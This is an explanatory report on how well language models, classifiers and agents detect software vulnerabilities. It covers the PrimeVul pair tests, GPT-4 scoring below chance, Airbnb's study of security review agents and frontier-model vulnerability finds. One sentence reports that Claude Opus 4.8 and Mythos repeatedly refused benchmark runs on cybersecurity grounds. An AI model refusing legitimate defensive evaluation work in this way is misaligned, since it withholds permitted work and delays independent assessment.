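F1 tends to fall when vulnerable functions become rarer, so that alone could explain part of such a drop. But recall does not depend on the base rate, and it fell just as steeply. On BigVul's pairs, StarCoder2 had a P-C of 35.23% and a P-V of 41.98%, which gives a recall of 77%. On PrimeVul's pairs both figures were 0.89%, a recall of under 2%, because the model had almost stopped flagging anything. What it had learned from BigVul, with its wrong labels and copied test functions, was of little use on newer code with better labels.

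Training StarCoder2 on PrimeVul itself raised its F1 score to 18.05%. Its VD-S was 89.64%, so it caught 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions within the limit of 126 false alarms. At least 36% of its flags would be correct, which a team might accept, but it would miss about nine in ten flaws. On the pairs, it judged both versions safe 88.30% of the time.

Ding and colleagues tried to improve the training of UniXcoder, a smaller model. Because vulnerable functions are rare, they penalised errors on them up to 40 times as heavily as errors on safe ones, but the model still missed about 90% of flaws at the VD-S limit. They also trained it to keep its internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions apart. That raised F1 from 21.43% to 24.46%, which alone would have suggested progress, but VD-S worsened slightly, from 89.21% to 90.50%.

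### How GPT-4 scored below random guessing

These classifiers differ considerably from the reviewers described earlier, which read an instruction and reply in words. Ding and colleagues tested two reviewers of that kind, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only on the 564 test pairs because of the cost of running the full test set.

They used two kinds of instruction. One showed the model a safe and a vulnerable function with the right answers, then asked for a bare yes or no on a new function. The other told the model to reason step by step before it gave a verdict. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul's vulnerable functions and three times as many benign ones. The table gives their results in per cent, with the last three columns calculated from the four outcomes:

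| Reviewer | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 76.8 | 73.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67 | 13.83 | 77.84 | 2.66 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 |
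| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24 | 5.32 | 90.96 | 2.48 | 6.6 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.30 | 8.16 | 88.30 | 1.24 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Random guessing | 22.70 | 26.24 | 26.42 | 24.65 | 48.9 | 50.9 | −2.0 |

GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning did best of the models, but it judged only 12.94% of the pairs correctly, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. (Random guessing should average 25%, but the 22.70% came from a single set of guesses.) Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was no better than random guessing.

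GPT-4 got fewer pairs right than random guessing because it usually gave both versions the same verdict, which is always wrong for one of them. It did this in 444 of the 564 pairs, or 79%, whereas coin flips do it about half the time. In the 120 pairs where GPT-4's verdicts differed, it was right in 73 and had the versions the wrong way round in 47. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The random guesses differed in 267 pairs and were right in 128 of them, slightly less than half.

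GPT-4 therefore scored below chance mainly because it rarely gave the two versions different verdicts. When it did, it was right more than half the time. Even so, it flagged 67.2% of the vulnerable functions and 62.6% of the repaired ones, a difference of only 4.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5 instead passed both versions most of the time, but the difference between its two rates was equally small.

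Cichoń and Dmitruk work out what a reviewer would score if it ignored the code and flagged each function with a fixed probability *p*:

P-V = *p*²

P-B = (1 − *p*)²

P-C = P-R = *p*(1 − *p*)

GPT-4 flagged 65% of the paired functions. With *p* at 65%, the formulas give a P-C of 23% and the same verdict on 54% of pairs. GPT-4 actually gave the same verdict on 79%, which a general readiness to flag code cannot explain. Its verdict more likely depended on the text that both versions share, which is most of each function. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same tendency in 64 of the 68 models they tested. The seven they ran on PrimeVul itself in 2026 judged between 7% and 18% of its pairs correctly.

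The test may also have understated GPT-4's ability. The published settings limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, which can cut off a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. When Cichoń and Dmitruk applied that limit to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, 19% of its replies across six benchmarks had no verdict. But with a limit 32 times as high, GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs rose by only about two percentage points on a sample of 90, well within the margin of error. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that a single function may not contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable.

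### How many of GPT-4's flags would be right

Half of the functions in a pair test are vulnerable, which is far from true of ordinary software. The precision formula given earlier shows what GPT-4's rates would mean at the 2.7% base rate of PrimeVul's full test set:

precision = (0.672 × 0.027) ÷ (0.672 × 0.027 + 0.626 × 0.973) ≈ 0.029

GPT-4 would flag 467 of the 695 vulnerable functions and nearly 15,800 of the 25,216 safe ones, so about 2.9% of its flags would be correct. A programmer would have to read about 35 flagged functions to find each real flaw. Flagging every function in the test set would give a precision of 2.7%, so GPT-4's review would add almost nothing.

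A higher base rate would raise precision without making the flags more informative. GPT-4 was only 1.07 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a repaired one, and a flag raises the odds of a flaw by that factor at any base rate. Firouzi and Ghafari found the flaw that the task invited in 39% of their samples of generated code. At GPT-4's flag rates, a flag on one of those samples would raise the probability of a flaw from 39% to about 41%.

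All of this assumes that GPT-4 would flag ordinary safe functions as often as repaired ones. Repaired functions are unusually hard to recognize as safe because they perform the same risky operation as the vulnerable version and differ only in the repair, while an ordinary function may do nothing risky.

StarCoder2's results suggest that the assumption can be badly wrong. After training on PrimeVul, it flagged 9.4% of the repaired functions in the pairs. Its accuracy and F1 score on the full test set imply that it caught about 85 vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 162 safe ones, only 0.6% of the safe functions. Roughly 34% of its flags were therefore correct, whereas a calculation from its pair results, like the one for GPT-4, would have predicted 3%.

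The 2.9% for GPT-4 is therefore probably too low. If it flagged 30% of ordinary safe functions and its recall stayed the same, its precision would be about 6%. If it flagged 10%, its precision would be about 16%. Ding and colleagues ran it only on pairs, so their results don't show which of these figures is closest.

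## Scores of newer models and the dispute over function-level tests

Two later studies suggest that models of GPT-4's generation flag ordinary safe functions very often. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 200 functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable. Nearly all of PrimeVul's safe functions are ordinary ones that no commit had to repair. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, caught 90% of the vulnerable functions, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 72% of the safe ones. If 2.7% of functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul overall, about 3% of its flags would be correct.

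In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 2,000 PrimeVul functions, keeping the realistic share of vulnerable ones. Its F1 score was 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for random guessing. That implies a precision of about 3% if recall was above 20%. Both results are close to the 2.9% calculated from GPT-4's pair scores, so the pessimistic estimate was roughly right for these models.

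### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later models do better, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Three Heads Are Better Than One* each used 435 PrimeVul pairs. *VulInstruct* counted a detection only if the model's explanation was also right, while *Three Heads Are Better Than One* scored only the verdicts. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested models available in May 2026 on 150 functions in C, Java and Python.

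| Reviewer | Study | Test set | Share vulnerable | Headline score | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weissberg and colleagues | 2,000 PrimeVul functions | under 3% | F1 5.3% | not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gao and colleagues | 200 PrimeVul functions | 52% | accuracy 69.5% | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Gao and colleagues | same | 52% | accuracy 67.3% | 71% | 36% |
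| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gao and colleagues | same | 52% | accuracy 54.5% | 93% | 87% |
| o3-mini | Gao and colleagues | same | 52% | accuracy 50.5% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zhu and colleagues | 435 PrimeVul pairs | 50% | accuracy 51.3% | 32% | 29% |
| VulInstruct with DeepSeek-V3 | Zhu and colleagues | same | 50% | precision 55.8% | 38% | 30% |
| VulnSage | *Three Heads Are Better Than One* | 435 PrimeVul pairs | 50% | pair accuracy 8.3% | 30% | 32% |
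| Vul-RAG | *Three Heads Are Better Than One* | same | 50% | pair accuracy 10.6% | 51% | 47% |
| SAVul | *Three Heads Are Better Than One* | same | 50% | pair accuracy 11.0% | 41% | 38% |
| VulTrial | *Three Heads Are Better Than One* | same | 50% | pair accuracy 22.1% | 57% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | Dahiya and colleagues | 150 functions in three languages | 52% | accuracy 70.7% | 74% | 33% |
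| Claude Opus 4.7 | Dahiya and colleagues | same | 52% | accuracy 78.0% | 91% | 36% |
| Codex 5.3 | Dahiya and colleagues | same | 52% | accuracy 83.3% | 82% | 15% |

The last two columns allow the fairest comparison, because neither rate depends on how many of the functions are vulnerable. The false positive rates in the Gao and Zhu rows are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags nearly every function and o3-mini flags very few, but each model's two rates are almost equal, so both do little better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4's rates are 38 percentage points apart in Gao and colleagues' test, and Codex 5.3's are 67 points apart in Dahiya and colleagues' test.

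Dahiya and colleagues are promoting their own model, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, which had the best result, with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate. They conclude that security needs specialised models. But out of 150 verdicts, their model got only six more right than Codex 5.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 26 of the 72 safe functions and Codex flagged 11, a gap that is less likely to be chance.

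These models probably score higher on this mix of languages than they would on PrimeVul, which contains only C and C++. On the C functions, four of the six general models had a recall of at least 95% but a precision of at most 58%. If about half of the C functions were vulnerable, those four models flagged more than two thirds of the safe ones. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that ordinary C practices, such as pointer arithmetic and manual memory management, lead the models to flag code whether or not it has a flaw.

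They also tried to test two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, but could not complete the runs because of repeated refusals on cybersecurity grounds. Such refusals can delay independent scores for the strongest models.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* compared its own system, ReasonVul, with five other language-model systems. Three of those had pair accuracies of 8% to 11%, GPTLens had 13.6% and VulTrial had 22.1%. In VulTrial, models play the prosecutor, defender, judge and jury in a trial. ReasonVul has three older models debate the code and passes it if they still disagree after two rounds. It judged 40.0% of the pairs correctly, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%.

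That would be a large advance, but the paper's figure for majority voting is hard to believe. The three models initially disagreed on 542 functions. Debate settled 72% of these correctly, compared with only about 9% for majority voting. With three voters and two possible verdicts, this would mean the outvoted model was right about 91% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tried to supply knowledge that the models lacked. Their example is a function that opens an encrypted TLS connection and retrieves the server's certificate but never checks that the certificate belongs to that server. An attacker with any valid certificate could therefore impersonate the server, but the code looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that the check is required. Their method, VulInstruct, derived this rule from the fix for such a flaw in libgadu, a messaging library, and used it to find the same omission in e2guardian,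 a web filter.

For each function, the system looks up similar past flaws and gives the reviewer the rules those flaws broke. On PrimeVul, its recall was 37.7% and its precision 55.8%, compared with 25.0% and 52.8% for GPTLens on the same model. Replacing the rules with the raw CVE descriptions they were drawn from lowered F1 from 45.0% to 36.5%. The rules helped Claude Sonnet 4 less, raising its recall from 32.0% to 35.8%.

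### Why the figures disagree

Gao and colleagues measured a recall of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4 on PrimeVul, while Zhu and colleagues measured 32% on the same dataset. The gap between the model's recall and its false positive rate was 38 points in the first study and under 3 in the second. The results probably differ because the studies chose safe functions differently and scored answers differently. Zhu and colleagues used the repaired version of each vulnerable function as the safe example, while Gao and colleagues drew theirs mostly from ordinary code. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare each of the model's explanations with the CVE description, the repair and the developer's commit message. If the model flagged a vulnerable function for the wrong reason, they counted a miss, while Gao and colleagues would have counted a success.

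Other systems' recall differed just as much between the two studies. Vul-RAG's recall was 51% in *Three Heads Are Better Than One* and 3% in Zhu and colleagues' test, while GPTLens's fell from 78% to 25%. The stricter scoring may not explain the whole drop, because the underlying models may also have differed. Still, a large share of the flags in verdict-only tests may be right by accident.

Gao and colleagues also report a pair score of 90.8% for GPT-4.1, about five times the best score among the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran on PrimeVul. The scores come from different tasks, because Gao and colleagues showed both versions of a function together rather than separately. They asked for a label for each, so the model could compare them and decide which was safer. GPT-4.1 gave the two versions different labels in 98% of the pairs. Its accuracy on single functions was only 59.8%.

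A reviewer of newly suggested code has no repaired version to compare it with, so the 90.8% is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 would do that job. It does suggest that the model can usually tell which of two versions is safer. The model may do so by understanding the flaw, but it could also prefer whichever version contains an extra check, or remember the published repair.

Scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. Gao and colleagues gave every model three versions of the same instruction, two of them paraphrases by GPT-4o, and averaged the results. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with one version than with another, and GPT-4.1 did much better with one version than with the other two. A study that uses only one version could therefore rank the same models quite differently.

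Small samples also make the scores less precise. With 200 functions, an accuracy of 69.5% has a margin of error of about six points, so Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5 in that test is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Wrong labels lower the scores, but not enough to explain why they are so low. If one in ten of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" functions is safe, a perfect reviewer would still reach about 95% accuracy on Gao and colleagues' set. VulInstruct did better on the hand-checked SVEN dataset, where its recall rose to 57.6% and its pair accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.7%. Better labels may have helped, but SVEN also covers only a few types of weakness, which may be easier to detect.

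Exposure to PrimeVul's public code during training would normally raise scores, and Gao and colleagues list it as a limitation of their results. The low pair scores suggest that any such exposure is rarely enough for models to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

The share of vulnerable functions affects what the scores mean in practice. VulInstruct's precision of 55.8% is only 5.8 points above the 50% that flagging every function would give. The table below applies the rates from three of the tests to two base rates, the 2.7% of PrimeVul's full test set and the 39% that Firouzi and Ghafari found in code generated for tasks where a flaw is easy to introduce.

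| Reviewer | Precision at a 2.7% base rate | Precision at a 39% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct with DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Gao and colleagues' test | 5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7% | 62% |
| Codex 5.3 | 13% | 77% |

At the lower base rate, about one in eight of Codex 5.3's flags would point to a real flaw, compared with roughly three in four at the higher rate. Both calculations assume that the models keep the same recall and false positive rate on new code. The differences between these studies give good reason to doubt that assumption.

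### What a count of variables can predict

A reviewer can also earn a fair score without finding any flaws. Weissberg and colleagues built a classifier that receives only 23 simple measurements of each function, not the code itself. These include the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops, and how often the function uses pointers or `goto`. They compared it on PrimeVul with five language models they had fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities.

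The classifier using the measurements had an F1 score of 20.3%. The best language model, UniXcoder, scored 20.7%, a difference within the variation between training runs. StarCoder2, with about a thousand times as many parameters as the classifier, scored 17.1%. The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the classifier's score.

This makes some sense, because a long function with many variables gives a programmer more chances to make a mistake, so flagging such functions will find more flaws than flagging at random. But the flag doesn't show what is wrong, and the method would fail on a pair. The two versions have nearly the same length and the same variables, so the classifier would almost always give them the same label, as StarCoder2 did in Ding and colleagues' test.

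Weissberg and colleagues then looked for signs that the language models rely on similar cues. Adding the 23 measurements to the models' internal representations changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average, so the representations apparently already contained that information. They also compared how the measurements and the models' output changed between earlier and later versions of the same functions, taken from the projects' histories. The measurements accounted for 42% of the variation for UniXcoder but almost none for the two largest models, StarCoder2 and CodeGen 2.5.

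There is therefore good evidence that the small models depend on simple measurements, but no such evidence for the larger ones. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models use other superficial features, because a deeper analysis should have produced better scores. That is plausible, but they did not identify any such features.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no special training for the task, scored far below the classifier. The better of two scanners, with a threshold on its warnings, reached 14.2%, nearly three times GPT-4o's score. These results predate the reasoning models in the table above. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Dahiya and colleagues compare their results with simple measurements. Some of the newer models' success may come from recognising the kind of function that tends to be vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on repaired functions, which would fit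 that explanation, but the stricter scoring could also be the cause.

### Judging a function without its callers

A deeper objection is that many of these questions cannot be answered from the function alone. Ding and colleagues themselves called for tests that include more of the surrounding program. Risse and Böhme developed the objection in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, most functions in widely used benchmarks cannot be classified reliably without knowing how the program calls and uses them. A reviewer may also need type declarations, global variables and the contents of other functions.

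The `read_numbers` function from earlier is an example. If every caller first rejects values of `n` above 1,000, the multiplication cannot overflow. If one caller takes `n` straight from a network message, an attacker may be able to exploit the overflow. The function's text is identical in both programs, so a person or model who sees only that text cannot be right about both.

A model that reviews a function in isolation has to assume something about its callers. The first agent in *AEGIS* deliberately treats every parameter, global variable and result from outside the function as untrusted. The system then fetches the missing code, and later agents discard the false alarms. A reviewer that assumed the callers check their input would judge the same function safe. Such assumptions may explain part of the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. A false alarm on an isolated function therefore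 doesn't prove that the model misread it.

Pair tests avoid much of this difficulty because the reviewer can make the same assumption about `n` for both versions. If it assumes the worst, it should flag the version without the size check and pass the version with it. If it flags both because of the overflow, it has failed to account for the added check. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* similarly defends pair accuracy as a measure that penalises models for flagging code too readily.

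This reply works better for some outcomes than for others. A reviewer that assumes the callers are safe can judge both versions safe without contradicting itself, but the test marks the pair as wrong. Flagging both can also be reasonable. The repaired `read_numbers` never checks whether `malloc` succeeded, so a strict reviewer could accept the size check and still report that the program may crash when memory runs out, which a test that scores only verdicts would record as a false alarm. Some repairs also depend on code elsewhere, for example when a developer replaces one helper function with a safer one that the reviewer cannot see.

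A pair test can therefore show that a reviewer notices a repair, but not that it can tell whether a function is exploitable in a particular program. The high scores Gao and colleagues got when they showed models both versions together suggest that stronger models usually notice the difference. When these models see only one version, they seem to lack a consistent standard for how much protection is enough.

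Missing context doesn't explain all the errors either. *AEGIS*, whose agents fetch relevant code from the rest of the repository, still misjudged 72% of the pairs. It judged 122 of 435 correctly, compared with 96 for the best existing system.

The objection is also weaker for generated code than for finished software. A newly generated function may not have callers yet, and someone may later call it with untrusted input. Assuming the worst is therefore sensible, as long as the programmer understands that a flag means "unsafe unless the callers check this" and not "exploitable now".

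### Reviewing code before it is finished

Many suggestions are only part of a function. An editor may propose just the next few lines, and a reviewer that waits for the rest gives its warning late. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecCodePRM* that existing tools are poorly suited to reviewing partial code, because scanners often need the whole program to be accurate and most detectors based on language models were trained on complete code with one label per sample.

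Their alternative is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a piece of work instead of only the final result. Here a step is a block of code that ends with a blank line. After each block, the model estimates whether that block is safe, given everything that came before it:

step score = probability of safe − probability of vulnerable

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a sudden drop suggests that the latest block introduced a flaw. To judge all the code so far, the system takes a weighted average of the scores. A block's weight is proportional to

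exp(−step score ÷ temperature)

where the temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the riskiest blocks dominate. Suppose three blocks score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. Their plain average is 0.37, which looks fairly safe. With a temperature of 0.5, the third block receives 90% of the weight and the total falls to −0.46. One dangerous block can therefore outweigh any reassurance from the harmless code around it. The same scores can also steer a generator, by ranking several possible next blocks and favouring the safer ones.

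Yu and colleagues report that the model outperforms general language models and specialised detectors on both complete and unfinished code. Some advantage on unfinished code is to be expected, since they trained the model for that task and the other detectors' developers did not.

The training labels have familiar weaknesses. When a vulnerable function has a known repair, any block the repair changed is labelled vulnerable, so an unrelated edit in the same commit would produce a false label, much like the logging calls that BigVul labelled as flaws. If the flaw is a missing check, the repair may only add a line, leaving nothing in the old version to label. Other labels come from scanners such as CodeQL, so flaws that the scanners miss may go unlabelled.

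Yu and colleagues also argue that experts can recognise a flaw after reading only 40% to 60% of the code. By their description, however, they measured how far into the code one must read to reach all the vulnerable parts. This shows that the evidence often appears before the end, but not that people recognise it there.

Even a perfect reviewer would sometimes have to guess what code comes next. In the insecure profile page, the first line of the function only reads the visitor's name, and the safe version contains the same line. The call to `jinja2.Template` introduces the danger, but the generator could still add `autoescape=True` until it closes the bracket. Waiting for a blank line before scoring the code avoids many premature warnings, but the profile page has no blank lines, so *SecCodePRM* would normally score it only once the function was complete.

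## Reviewers that search the whole repository

A reviewer that can open the rest of the program can check how a function's callers behave instead of guessing. Such a reviewer is usually an *agent*, a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, such as one that opens files. On each turn, the model either requests a tool or writes its final report. The surrounding software runs the requested tool and adds the result to the text the model reads on its next turn.

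### How an agent checks a change

Suppose a generator adds a page to the Flask website where customers can view their invoices:

```python
@app.route("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = load_invoice(invoice_id)
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
```

The page escapes its output because it uses `render_template()`, but the invoice number comes from the web address, where a visitor can type any number. Whether the page is safe depends on `load_invoice`, whose code is not in these four lines. It may return only invoices that belong to the logged-in customer, which would be safe. If it instead returns whichever invoice has that number, any customer can read everyone else's. This would be an *authorisation flaw*, a failure to check whether users have permission to do what they ask.

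An agent might review the change like this:

1. It receives its instructions and the *diff*, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes.
2. It lists the project's folders and opens the changed file to read the surrounding code.
3. It follows the data. The visitor supplies `invoice_id`, which goes into `load_invoice`, so the agent finds the file that defines `load_invoice` and reads it.
4. It looks for a permission check in `load_invoice`, in the page's own function and in any code that runs before every request.
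5. It reports the file, the lines, what an attacker could do and how to repair the flaw, or it returns an empty list.

An agent that searches a whole repository has no diff to start from, so it first finds the places where outside data enters the program. In both diff review and whole-repository review, the model chooses which file to open next and when to stop, so it may give a verdict without reading the line that determines whether the code is vulnerable.

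### How Airbnb turned repaired flaws into tests

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), Airbnb engineers Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured how often agents find real flaws in the company's own code. They started with confirmed vulnerabilities from Airbnb's records, reported by outsiders the company pays for finding flaws, security firms it hired to attack its systems, and its own engineers. They kept only flaws that had been repaired by a change to the application's code. This makes it possible to check each test case, because the flaw must be present just before the repair and gone just after it.

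The repository test used the code as it stood immediately before each repair. A language model checked that the flaw was detectable in that version but not in the repaired one, and the 49 cases that passed became the test set.

The pull-request test required one more step because the records did not identify which change introduced each flaw. A language model looked at what the repair removed, then searched the project's history for the change that added it. One researcher confirmed each match by hand, which left 40 cases. The researchers dropped flaws that several pull requests created together, for example when one added vulnerable code behind a switch and a later one turned the switch on. Such flaws are probably harder to catch in a single review, so leaving them out makes the test somewhat easier.

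The agents worked from the instructions of Airbnb's own production reviewer. They could open a file, list a folder and search for file names, for up to 60 turns, but they could not search the text inside files or run the program. Nobody told them what the flaw was, or whether there was one. A separate model, the judge, then compared the agent's findings with the original vulnerability report. It decided whether a developer who acted on those findings would have substantially mitigated the flaw, and answered yes, no or unknown. The *discovery rate* is the share of cases with a yes:

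| Model | Pull requests (40 cases) | 95% confidence interval | Repositories (49 cases) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 37.5–67.1% | 61.2% | 47.2–73.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 20.1–48.0% | 71.4% | 57.6–82.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% | 36.7% | 24.7–50.7% |

The discovery rate is a form of recall. The study did not measure precision, because Airbnb's records contain only reported flaws, so an extra finding could be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had noticed.

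The intervals are wide because there are few cases. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri made seven comparisons between models or sets of instructions, and only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Sonnet 4.6's lead over Opus 4.7 on repositories was not among the seven, but those two intervals do not overlap either. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 is better at either task.

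The results are also uncertain because the judge was GPT-5.5, which graded its own findings as well as its competitors'. On pull requests, it answered "unknown" in seven of Sonnet 4.6's cases but only one each for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. If all seven were successes, Sonnet 4.6's rate would be 50%, almost level with GPT-5.5's. The researchers did not check the judge against human verdicts at scale, and they ran each test only once.

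The choice of cases could bias the rates in either direction. Every flaw in the pull-request test got past whatever checks Airbnb used when the code was merged, so these flaws are probably harder to catch than average. But somebody eventually found all of them, and flaws that are still undiscovered may be even harder to catch.

The researchers also tried to improve the instructions by giving GPT-5.5 the records of the failed reviews and the reports of the missed flaws, and having it propose changes. GPT-5.5's own rates rose to 57.5% on pull requests and 67.3% on repositories, but gains of that size could easily be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6's rates fell slightly.

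### Why the agents missed flaws

The software saved every tool request and reply, so the researchers could see what each agent had read before it gave its verdict.

In 12 of the 40 pull-request cases, Opus 4.7 returned an empty list without opening any files. Most were small diffs, such as a one-line change to a parameter, a new feature switch, an added dependency or an edited configuration file. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri point out that authorisation flaws commonly enter a program through these kinds of changes.

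In the repository test, the instructions required the agent to map every entry point, trace data from users to dangerous operations and check that each entry point had working access control. Opus 4.7 then made 16.1 tool requests per case on average, up from 5.8, and its discovery rate doubled from 17.5% to 36.7%. The researchers conclude that the ability was there and the pull-request task had failed to trigger it. (They cite a rise to 45%, but that figure comes from after the attempt to improve the instructions.)

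This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. They used different sets of cases, and the repository instructions included worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb and a list of modified files for the agent to start from. If the repair later changed those files, the agent would have known roughly where to look.

Sonnet 4.6 read much more, with an average of 25.3 tool requests per pull request, yet it reported nothing in 74% of the cases it missed. In some of these cases, it identified risky code but stopped after it found a safeguard on a neighbouring function, without checking that the safeguard covered the risky code. On the invoice page, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that `show_invoice` checks who owns an invoice because a nearby page does.

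In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same code, which let callers bypass a permission check. Sonnet 4.6 described it as an unconventional way to write the program, while GPT-5.5 found that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in.

The agent's instructions may explain part of why it didn't report these flaws. For pull requests, Airbnb instructed it to report only problems the change introduced, to leave out findings below a set confidence, and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over producing noise. Airbnb accepted some missed flaws in return for fewer false alarms, but a study that measures only recall can't show whether the trade was worthwhile.

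GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. In three repository cases, it opened the file that contained the flaw but reported nothing. The code used the Java library SnakeYAML unsafely to read YAML, a text format for settings and other data. In SnakeYAML's default mode, a YAML file can specify which types of Java object the program creates. An attacker who supplies the file can use this to run their own code on the server. The vulnerability is publicly recorded as CVE-2022-1471, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Sonnet 4.6 identified it reliably.

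As with `jinja2.Template`, the danger comes from a default that does not appear in the code. The call itself is recognisable, so a scanner can match it with a simple rule. A team that relied on GPT-5.5 alone would have missed a well-known flaw that a much cheaper tool could find. All three models also missed some other kinds of flaw, such as those in which data passes through several services before it becomes dangerous.

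Sonnet 4.6's misses in the repository test were less clear-cut, because it reported an average of five other findings in each case it missed. In one case, an *endpoint* (an address at which a program accepts requests) exposed private messages. Sonnet 4.6 overlooked it but reported missing permission checks on five related endpoints. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri consider such findings useful in practice. They would be if they are real, but the study did not verify them.

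### What small edits require

Code suggestions are often as short as the diffs that Opus 4.7 approved without reading anything. An edit's size is a poor guide to its danger, since the invoice page takes four lines and the unsafe profile page differs from a safe one by a single argument. A reviewer of suggested code should therefore open the changed file, trace each outside value to where the program uses it, and read the permission check that covers that exact route.

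The software that runs the agent could enforce some of this, for example by rejecting an empty report if the agent has not opened any files. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not test such a rule. The rule would make every review slower and more expensive, and it would not have helped with the YAML flaw, because GPT-5.5 had already read the right file.

### What frontier models have found in real software

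These discovery rates seem modest beside what companies report from longer searches. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a team of vulnerability researchers at Google, built an agent called Big Sleep that looks for unknown flaws. It had found its first one in real software by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In 2025 it found CVE-2025-6965, a flaw in the database library SQLite that only attackers had known about. Google Cloud credits this discovery to both Big Sleep and Google's intelligence on attackers, so the agent started with clues.

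Google has since used its Gemini models to find, sort and patch flaws in the Chrome browser, as Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes. The two Chrome versions from June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the 1,036 fixed in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). Those totals cover all security fixes, not only those for flaws Gemini found.

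The most detailed account is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It describes a simple search procedure using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then work through the files, starting with the highest-rated. Unlike Airbnb's agents, they can run the program, so an agent that suspects a flaw can try to trigger it and attach a working attack to its report. A final agent reads each report and filters out trivial problems.

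One search of this kind found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw combined two mistakes in the code that tracks which pieces of data have arrived over the network. The code did not check where an acknowledged range of data began, and its method of comparing two positions failed when they were about two billion apart. An attacker could use both mistakes to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections.

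Another search found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that processes video. FFmpeg numbered the sections of each video frame but also used the number 65,535 to mean "no section". A frame with 65,536 sections would contain a real section numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg would write outside its memory. People had reviewed this code for years, and automated tools had tested it on huge numbers of random videos, but neither had found the flaw.

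Alongside the model, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners used Mythos Preview on their own software. After a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

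Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' figures, but Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
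| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

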